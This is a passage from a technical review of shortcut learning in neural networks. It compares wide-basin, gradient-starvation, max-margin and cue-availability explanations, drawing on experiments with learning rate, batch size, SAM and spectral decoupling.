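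The researchers checked this by recording the largest share of a batch's loss that came from exceptions at any point in training. ResNet18 networks with a higher peak share were also more accurate on the test images. This fits the mechanism, but the correlation is across learning rates, so some other effect of the learning rate could also explain it.

The timing of the learning rate's effect is further evidence against the wide-basin explanation. ResNet18 networks trained on Colored MNIST with various initial learning rates showed the same pattern as with constant rates, even though each rate was cut to a tenth after 1,000 updates. In a related experiment on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a high rate had almost its full effect within the first 1,000 updates. If large steps worked by driving the network out of sharp solutions, they should also matter at the end of training, when the network is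 near a solution. The early effect fits an explanation based on which features the network learns first and what then displaces them.

### Batch size as a game

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about batch size by treating training as a game. In their model, each training image is a player that chooses between two strategies, pushing the parameters towards the intended feature or towards the shortcut. Its payoff is how much its own loss falls after the update, which depends on the strategies of the other images in the batch. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, and images occasionally switch strategies at random.

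The following payoffs come from their formula, for a network that has already learned something of the shortcut but nothing of the intended feature (their settings γ = 0.5, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.4):

| An image that pushes towards | Payoff when the others push towards the intended feature | Payoff when the others push towards the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Shortcut | 0.3 | 0.6 |

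The payoff is highest when all the images push towards the intended feature, because the network has more left to learn from it. But an image that does so alone gets a negative payoff. In full-batch training, the intended feature has the higher payoff only when more than about 57% of the images already push towards it. If half do, its payoff is 0.3 and the shortcut's is 0.45, so more images switch to the shortcut. Li and colleagues prove that, as random switches become rare, full-batch training ends with every image pushing towards the shortcut.

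In this game, the shortcut wins because more of the possible starting proportions lead to it, so it has a wider basin of attraction. But this basin is in the space of the images' strategies, not the network's parameters, and it depends on the batch size. With one image per batch, each image is paired only with its own strategy. The payoff is then 1.2 for the intended feature and 0.6 for the shortcut, regardless of the other images' strategies. Li and colleagues prove that when a large enough dataset is divided into random batches, every image ends up pushing towards the intended feature.

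The proofs rest on the strong assumptions that the network has separate parts for the two features, that the strategies pull in perpendicular directions, and that the amount the network has learned from each feature meets a certain condition. The division into batches applies to a weighted number of images, so Li and colleagues describe the match with real small-batch training as approximate.

They tested this on the same coloured digits as in their study of variance. Networks trained with full batches and with batches of 128 both fitted the training data completely. The gradients for individual images separated mainly by colour after full-batch training and mainly by digit class after small-batch training. On ordinary test images, where colour again matched the label 90% of the time, accuracy was 97.1% with full batches and 98.1% with small ones. A pure colour rule would have scored 90%,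 so both networks relied substantially on the digits. The networks misclassified at most 29% and 19% of the images with mismatched colours, assuming every error fell on such an image. In a separate comparison of several batch sizes, their measure of shortcut bias also fell with smaller batches. This agrees with the theory, but the difference in accuracy is small.

### Training for flatness directly

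*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) should offer a more direct test, because its designers intended it to find flat solutions. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current parameters. SAM lowers the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them:

minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all ε of length at most ρ

In practice, the optimiser takes a short step uphill, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. In the earlier sketch of a flat dip and a narrow hole, moving 0.02 from the bottom raises the loss by 0.00002 in the dip and by 0.02 in the hole, so this objective favours the dip.

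If shortcuts were the flattest solutions and SAM found flat solutions, SAM should increase shortcut use. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that SAM improves feature quality by balancing how the network learns the available features. On this account, the benefit comes from how SAM changes the updates, and the final solution need not be flatter.

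Barsbey and colleagues included an adaptive version, ASAM, which scales the perturbation to the size of the weights. The table gives the range of test accuracies they obtained by varying one setting at a time. In Colored MNIST, the shortcut is the digit's colour. In MNIST-CIFAR, which joins a digit to a photograph, the photograph determines the label and the digit is the shortcut.

| Setting varied | Double MNIST | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
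|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 88.1–96.4% | 72.3–92.2% | 24.3–47.5% |
| Batch size | 85.4–96.6% | 68.4–90.3% | 26.0–46.2% |
| ASAM distance ρ | 85.7–95.8% | 68.7–91.0% | 26.3–34.1% |

The ranges do not show which setting produced each extreme. But the low ends for batch size and ASAM are close to ResNet18's accuracy at the lowest learning rate, so both changes seem to have reduced shortcut use. ASAM helped about as much as a high learning rate on both digit datasets, but much less on MNIST-CIFAR.

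Even if SAM reduces shortcut use, it may do so without finding a flatter solution. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that standard techniques, including SAM, often led to sharper solutions by scale-free measures. SAM optimizes for low loss within a small radius, while those measures capture different properties.

### Does the prediction fail?

The experiments differ in how often the training data contradict the shortcut:

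| Study | Training images that contradict the shortcut | Change in training | Shortcut use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suhail and Sethi | None | Higher learning rate | More |
| Barsbey and colleagues | 2.5% or 10% | Higher learning rate | Less |
| Li and colleagues | 10% | Smaller batches | Less |
| Barsbey and colleagues | 2.5% or 10% | ASAM | Apparently less |

The prediction does not hold for shortcuts in general. More random training reduced shortcut use on several datasets and in many networks, including a case where the cue was position.

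The wide-basin explanation could still hold for perfectly confounded data, because exceptions change which solutions exist. In Double MNIST, reading only the right digit gives the wrong label for 1,500 of the 60,000 training images, so it is not a solution unless the network also memorises those exceptions. Identifying the exceptions takes about 10,000 bits, and recording their labels takes almost 5,000 more. By the simplicity bound with a = 1, a rule that reads the left digit would therefore have the higher maximum probability even if it were nearly 15,000 bits more complex than the right-digit rule without the exceptions. The solutions with the most volume could therefore be those that use the intended feature, and a preference for volume would then reduce shortcut use, as the experiments found.

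Barsbey and colleagues offer some support for this reading, with initial evidence that the wide minima reached with large learning rates are associated with greater use of the intended feature. Scimeca and colleagues found flatter loss surfaces around solutions that use colour, the favoured cue, but their data contained no exceptions. Both results can be correct, because the flattest solution may depend on the data. If so, the wide-basin explanation is harder to test, because researchers must measure the basin volumes for each dataset before making a prediction.

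Suhail and Sethi's experiment with white squares is the closest match to the original argument. The prediction holds there, but this is weak support because they made no comparison at equal training loss.

A better experiment would vary the share of exceptions from zero upwards, train each network to the same loss at several learning rates, and estimate the volume around each solution with a measure that does not depend on scale. If Barsbey and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the benefit of a high learning rate should disappear when there are no exceptions. The wide-basin explanation makes the stronger prediction that a high learning rate should increase reliance on the shortcut when exceptions are rare enough that the shortcut solutions are the larger set.

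## Explanations from the order in which features are learned

Barsbey and colleagues' results suggest that the features a network learns first can matter more than the width of the region where training ends. Several researchers have developed this idea into an alternative to the wide-basin explanation of shortcuts. They propose that a network learns the easiest cue first, and once that cue labels the training images correctly, too little error remains for the network to learn the others. The two explanations could both be true, since whatever makes a cue quick to learn may also give its solutions a larger volume of parameter space.

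### How one learned cue weakens the signal for another

Let the label y be +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7, and let f be the network's output. The *margin* m = yf is positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope with respect to the margin has size

1/(1 + e^m)

and every parameter's gradient for that image contains this factor. The factor is close to its maximum of 1 when the network is confidently wrong, 0.5 when the output is zero, and about 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If position alone gives an image a margin of 5, the weights that detect shape therefore receive about 1/75 of the signal that the same image gave them at an output of zero.

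The signal never disappears completely, but learning becomes very slow. If a single weight controls the margin and the steps are small, reaching a margin of 10 takes about 145 times as many updates as reaching 5.

A linear model shows how much shape the network learns before this happens. Suppose position enters the model as +3 or −3 and shape as +1 or −1, with the two always agreeing. The gradient for the position weight is then three times the gradient for the shape weight at every update. If both weights start at zero, the position weight stays three times as large. Its input is also three times as large, so position contributes nine times as much to the output as shape. At a margin of 5, position supplies 4.5 and shape 0.5. Without the positional cue, shape would have to supply all 5. If position entered as ±5 instead, shape would supply only 0.19.

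In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. Tachet and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where they studied features that differ in frequency. In their model, a feature present in most images of a class slows the learning of a rarer one. In the 3s and 7s, position and shape are both present in every image, so the difference between them has to come from strength.

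Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs between two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof covers two-class tasks, cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, and networks so wide that their output is approximately linear in the changes to their parameters. They also showed the effect in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When a small shift let a straight line separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this.

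### Penalising large outputs

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called *spectral decoupling*, which replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, equal to (λ/2)f² for an image with output f. In their wide-network approximation, this stops the features from interfering with each other's learning.

They tested spectral decoupling on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that identified every digit correctly by shape would have scored 75%. Ordinary training scored 23.7%, spectral decoupling 68.4%, and a network trained on grey images 73.0%.

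The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. On blank coloured images, it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4%, about what a colour rule would score. But its answers from colour were less confident, so the shape could outweigh them when a digit was present. This supports the idea that the damage comes mainly from what the network fails to learn after the shortcut. The result shows that such a penalty can work, but the researchers chose the penalty's strength using the test images, so it doesn't show that a user without those images would find the right setting.

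The penalty also doesn't favor either position or shape when the two are perfectly confounded in the data. It depends only on the outputs, and a position rule and a shape rule can give the same outputs on every training image.

### A preference for large margins

Slow learning does not explain why a network would still use the shortcut after very long training, especially if the data contain exceptions. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this with a linear model that had 300 inputs. One input, the intended feature, was the label itself, coded as +1 or −1. Another was a shortcut of +10 or −10 whose sign matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise.

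The model was trained on 1,000 examples and tested on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, it labelled every training example correctly and its training loss was around 10⁻⁹, but it still scored below 40% on the test. On test examples that contradicted the shortcut, it scored about 30%.

Puli and colleagues trace this to a known property of gradient descent with cross-entropy. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, the loss can always fall further if the weights grow, and their direction slowly approaches that of the *max-margin* solution, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

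The shortcut reaches a given margin with a smaller weight because its input is larger. It gets the exceptions wrong, but the model can correct those errors by memorising the exceptions' noise. Suppose there are 10 exceptions and 10,000 noise inputs. A shortcut weight of 0.13 gives ordinary examples a margin of 1.3 and exceptions a margin of −1.3. Small weights that match the exceptions' noise can raise each exception's margin by about 2.6 while typically changing other examples' margins by less than 0.1. The squares of all these weights, including the shortcut weight, add up to about 0.024. A model that used only the intended feature would need a weight of 1, whose square is 1.

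Their theorem generalizes this. The max-margin solution almost certainly gives the shortcut more influence than the intended feature if fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, the noise has enough dimensions for the number of exceptions, and the shortcut's input is large enough. That solution then does no better than chance on new exceptions. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

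The same preference applies when there are no exceptions. If the shortcut input is ±10 and the intended feature is ±1, the max-margin solution, ignoring the noise, gets 100 times as much of its output from the shortcut as from the intended feature.

### Large margins and wide regions

Basins of attraction cannot explain which solution the linear model reaches, because its loss is convex and training leads in the same direction from every starting point. But the max-margin solution is wide in another sense. Changing the weights by a vector of length r changes an example's output by at most r times the length of the input, and the inputs in this experiment all have similar lengths. Among weight settings of the same size, the max-margin solution therefore allows the largest change in any direction before the model misclassifies a training example.

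The preference for large margins complements the wide-basin explanation. It also leads to a solution in the widest part of the set of correct weights, but the weights drift there slowly late in training, and wide regions don't need to capture more of the starting points. This argument is exact only for linear models.

Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes early training but does not explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later. They also show that an assumption in the theory of gradient starvation fails for their linear task, although spectral decoupling works on it. They argue that spectral decoupling works because its penalty encourages equal margins. The intended feature can give every example the same margin, while a shortcut gives ordinary examples larger margins than exceptions to the shortcut. They prove that with more examples than input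 dimensions, a linear model with exactly equal margins must use only the intended feature. The proof needs the exceptions, because without them a shortcut would also give equal margins.

They tested four loss functions that discourage large margins, including spectral decoupling. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was between 75.9% and 80.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. When they chose the training settings without background labels, accuracy was between 74.5% and 78.7%, compared with 69.1%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but all four losses also beat ordinary training on the two other datasets they tried.

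The account also leads to a different explanation of why large learning rates reduce shortcut use. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate, combined with a strong penalty on large weights, makes training unstable and keeps margins from growing. Barsbey and colleagues argue that a large rate makes the outputs extreme, so that the exceptions dominate the loss. Recording the margins of ordinary examples and exceptions throughout training would help decide between the two explanations.

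### A linear shortcut beside an XOR rule

Linear models cannot show how a network learns a feature that requires several inputs together. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses such a case. Each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they agree, a rule known as *exclusive or* (XOR). Neither of these inputs predicts the label on its own. The third input is the shortcut and equals the label except in a share λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are random.

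The location shortcut in the stars and moons example had this structure. Here XOR is the intended rule, and the shortcut is simpler.

The theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network whose layers are trained together from small random weights, with a large fresh batch of examples at each update. It also assumes that exceptions are extremely rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. After about as many updates as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on ordinary examples and close to 0% on exceptions, with probability approaching 1 as d grows.

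Training passes through these stages:

1. In a very short first stage, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's effect on the output.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this stage, the network's labels follow the shortcut almost completely.
3. For the rest of training, the margins on ordinary examples are large, so the shortcut grows more slowly. The same large margins now suppress the growth of the XOR weights exponentially.

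The last stage is a form of gradient starvation, and the proof does not rely on the wide-network approximation that Pezeshki and colleagues used.

The network can learn XOR later if exceptions are common enough to keep the suppression weak. The shortcut stops growing when the average margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), because the gradients from the exceptions and the ordinary examples then cancel. This margin is 2.2 if 10% of the examples are exceptions and 4.6 if 1% are. In simulations with 100 inputs, several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 updates. The network then had separate groups of units for XOR and the shortcut, and it never completely forgot the shortcut.

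LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they calculate how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut in a simplified one-unit model. If the XOR weights start with a length of 0.01, reducing the exceptions from 10% to 1% makes this take nearly five times as long. The time grows without limit as exceptions become rarer.

The theorem complements the wide-basin explanation by showing that the shortcut's basin is very wide, in the sense that nearly every random start has led to the shortcut at the time the theorem covers. The proof explains this by growth rates and does not use flatness or volume. When exceptions are more common, a network can follow the shortcut at one point in training and XOR at another, which a basin defined by where training ends does not describe.

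### Predictivity and availability

In the examples above, the shortcut has an advantage because it is larger or simpler. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) distinguish this advantage from how well a cue predicts the label. A cue's *predictivity* is the probability that a rule using only that cue gives the right label. Its *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

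They generated examples from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, and embedded them in 100 inputs. They could make the shortcut more available by multiplying its part of the input by a constant, without changing how predictive it was. Neither feature was perfectly predictive, so even the best possible classifier relied partly on the shortcut. They therefore measured *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's.

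When both cues were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the more available cue even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it. Hermann and colleagues also prove, using approximations for very wide two-layer networks, that availability causes a bias with ReLU units but not with linear ones.

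Puli and colleagues' linear model did rely heavily on a shortcut because of the shortcut's size, but their data were different. When neither cue is perfect and the classes overlap, a linear model has a single best set of weights, and it can compensate for a larger input with a smaller weight. In Puli and colleagues' task, as in a perfectly confounded dataset, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, so the size of the inputs can determine which set the model learns.

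Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger object, even when the smaller one was more predictive. The researchers suggest that networks may depend on backgrounds partly because backgrounds cover more pixels than the objects in front of them.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found a similar pattern in images such as tissue scans and fabric samples. Networks relied mostly on gradual changes across the image, such as shading, although fine texture predicted the class better. Removing the gradual changes from the training and test images improved accuracy by up to 40% on images altered in other ways, such as with added fog, and by up to 10% on ordinary tests, so the shortcut was harmful even on data like the training data.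 The experiment fits the idea of availability, but it does not measure which features the networks learned first.

### A common cause in a linear model

Availability may be a common cause of fast learning and large volume. In the earlier linear model, with position at ±3 and shape at ±1, suppose training uses squared error and the output should equal the label. Every solution then satisfies

3w_p + w_s = 1

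where w_p and w_s are the weights for position and shape. The loss has the same curvature at all these solutions, so flatness cannot favour any of them.

If one draws both weights from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and keeps only the pairs that fit the data, about 66% of those pairs follow position when the cues disagree. Gradient descent starting from weights drawn the same way also learns a position rule in about 66% of runs, because it moves each starting point straight to the nearest solution. With a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all the solutions follow position by either method. If the two cues had the same size, half of the solutions would follow position.

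In this model, the volume argument and the learning argument lead to exactly the same result. Both depend on the size of the cue, so an experiment that only makes a cue larger cannot distinguish between them. Their results may differ in a deep network, where the curvature varies between solutions and the features change during training.

### More data can change the choice

The compression experiments of Marty and colleagues showed that the number of training images can also change which cue a network relies on. The more reliable the shortcut, the more data a network needs before it switches to the intended feature. In the earlier example, colour matched the label 75% of the time and lost its advantage at about 4,900 images. If it matched 90% of the time, each label would take 0.47 bits to encode instead of 0.81, and the switch would come at about 8,500 images. In their experiments, networks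 did switch with fewer images when colour was less reliable. When the competing cue required memorising pixel patterns, adding more patterns delayed the switch to it.

Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pretraining could have a similar effect to adding data. A pretrained network already contains information about complex features, so the intended rule would need fewer extra bits and the switch could come earlier.

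These results contradict the idea that a cue has a basin of fixed width, but they fit the version of the volume argument that takes the data into account. As with the exceptions in Double MNIST, each new image that the simpler rule predicts poorly counts against that rule, until the better-fitting rule has the advantage. The results fit an explanation based on learning speed equally well, because Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's complexity from how many examples a network needs to learn it. The results therefore suggest a common cause but don't show which mechanism is responsible.

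### When a saturated shortcut helps

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) can also work against the shortcut, because once ordinary examples have large margins, the exceptions can dominate the updates, as in Barsbey and colleagues' explanation of large learning rates. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) call this state *shortcut saturation* and argue that it can help a network learn the intended rule.

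They trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. In one version, the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. In the other, it was whether the first number was, which makes it a positional cue. They varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer and counted a run as successful if it ever labelled all 2,048 test examples that contradicted the shortcut correctly. Each figure is the share of 30 runs that succeeded:

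| Network | Shortcut | Right in 50% of examples | Right in 70% | Right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | Largest number | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | Largest number | 0% | 43% | 77% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | First number | 0% | 67% | 77% |

A more reliable shortcut was harder for the one-layer network to escape, as one would expect if the shortcut had a wide basin, but it made the two-layer networks more likely to learn the intended rule. With the largest number as the shortcut and 90% reliability, the contradicting examples produced about 9 times as much gradient as the ordinary ones in the one-layer network and about 17 times as much in the two-layer network. The one-layer network still failed to learn the intended rule, so a large gradient from the contradicting examples was not enough by itself.

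Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational. Another explanation is that this task is unusually hard when the shortcut carries no information. No group of fewer than all five numbers predicts whether the sum is odd, so gradient descent has little signal to start from. Any correlation could provide a starting point. Results from a three-class version support this. An uninformative shortcut in that version is right 33% of the time, and two-layer networks succeeded in 0% of runs at that rate. They succeeded in 90% of runs when the shortcut was right half the time, and in 93% when it was right in only 15% of examples. In the last case, the shortcut was wrong most of the time, so following it could not have brought the loss on most examples close to zero.

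With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer runs learned the intended rule, but 15 of those later lost it.

The two-layer results contradict a version of the wide-basin explanation in which a network that enters the shortcut's region tends to stay there. They are compatible with a claim about the volume of final solutions, because a pure shortcut rule mislabels the exceptions and so is not a solution to this task.

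### Early reliability of a cue

A network's earlier training can affect its choice even when the final training data stay the same. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* tested this on digits drawn with textures. In the first phase of training, the texture matched the digit with probability p. In the second, the texture was a strong shortcut for every network. The tests used digits whose texture belonged to a different class, so a network had to follow one or the other. These are the results after one pass through the second-phase data:

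| Network | p in the first phase | Labelled by digit | Labelled by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.25 | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Small convolutional | 0.75 | 12.5% | 77.6% |
| Small convolutional | 1.00 | 3.2% | 90.1% |
| Small attention-based | 0.25 | 95.4% | 1.8% |
| Small attention-based | 1.00 | 48.0% | 40.1% |

Networks first trained on data with unreliable textures relied on texture much less after the second phase of training. This contradicts the simplest version of the volume argument, in which the final data and the architecture determine the outcome. It is compatible with basins of attraction, since different first phases give the networks different starting points for the second.

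But the effect may not last. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with textures, before the second phase, networks trained with p = 0.10 labelled 30.5% of the conflicting images by the object, compared with 8.8% for p = 0.75. After one pass through the second-phase data, the figure for p = 0.10 had fallen to 4.7%. After 48 passes, every network labelled all the conflicting images by texture.

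These networks, trained on photographs, had learned the objects poorly, so they still made many errors when the reliable texture appeared, and using the texture was the quickest way to correct them. A wide basin around the texture rule would lead to the same outcome. A more informative test would be to train a network until it recognised the objects almost perfectly and then add the reliable texture. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with a single changed pixel as the shortcut, and the network still switched to it.
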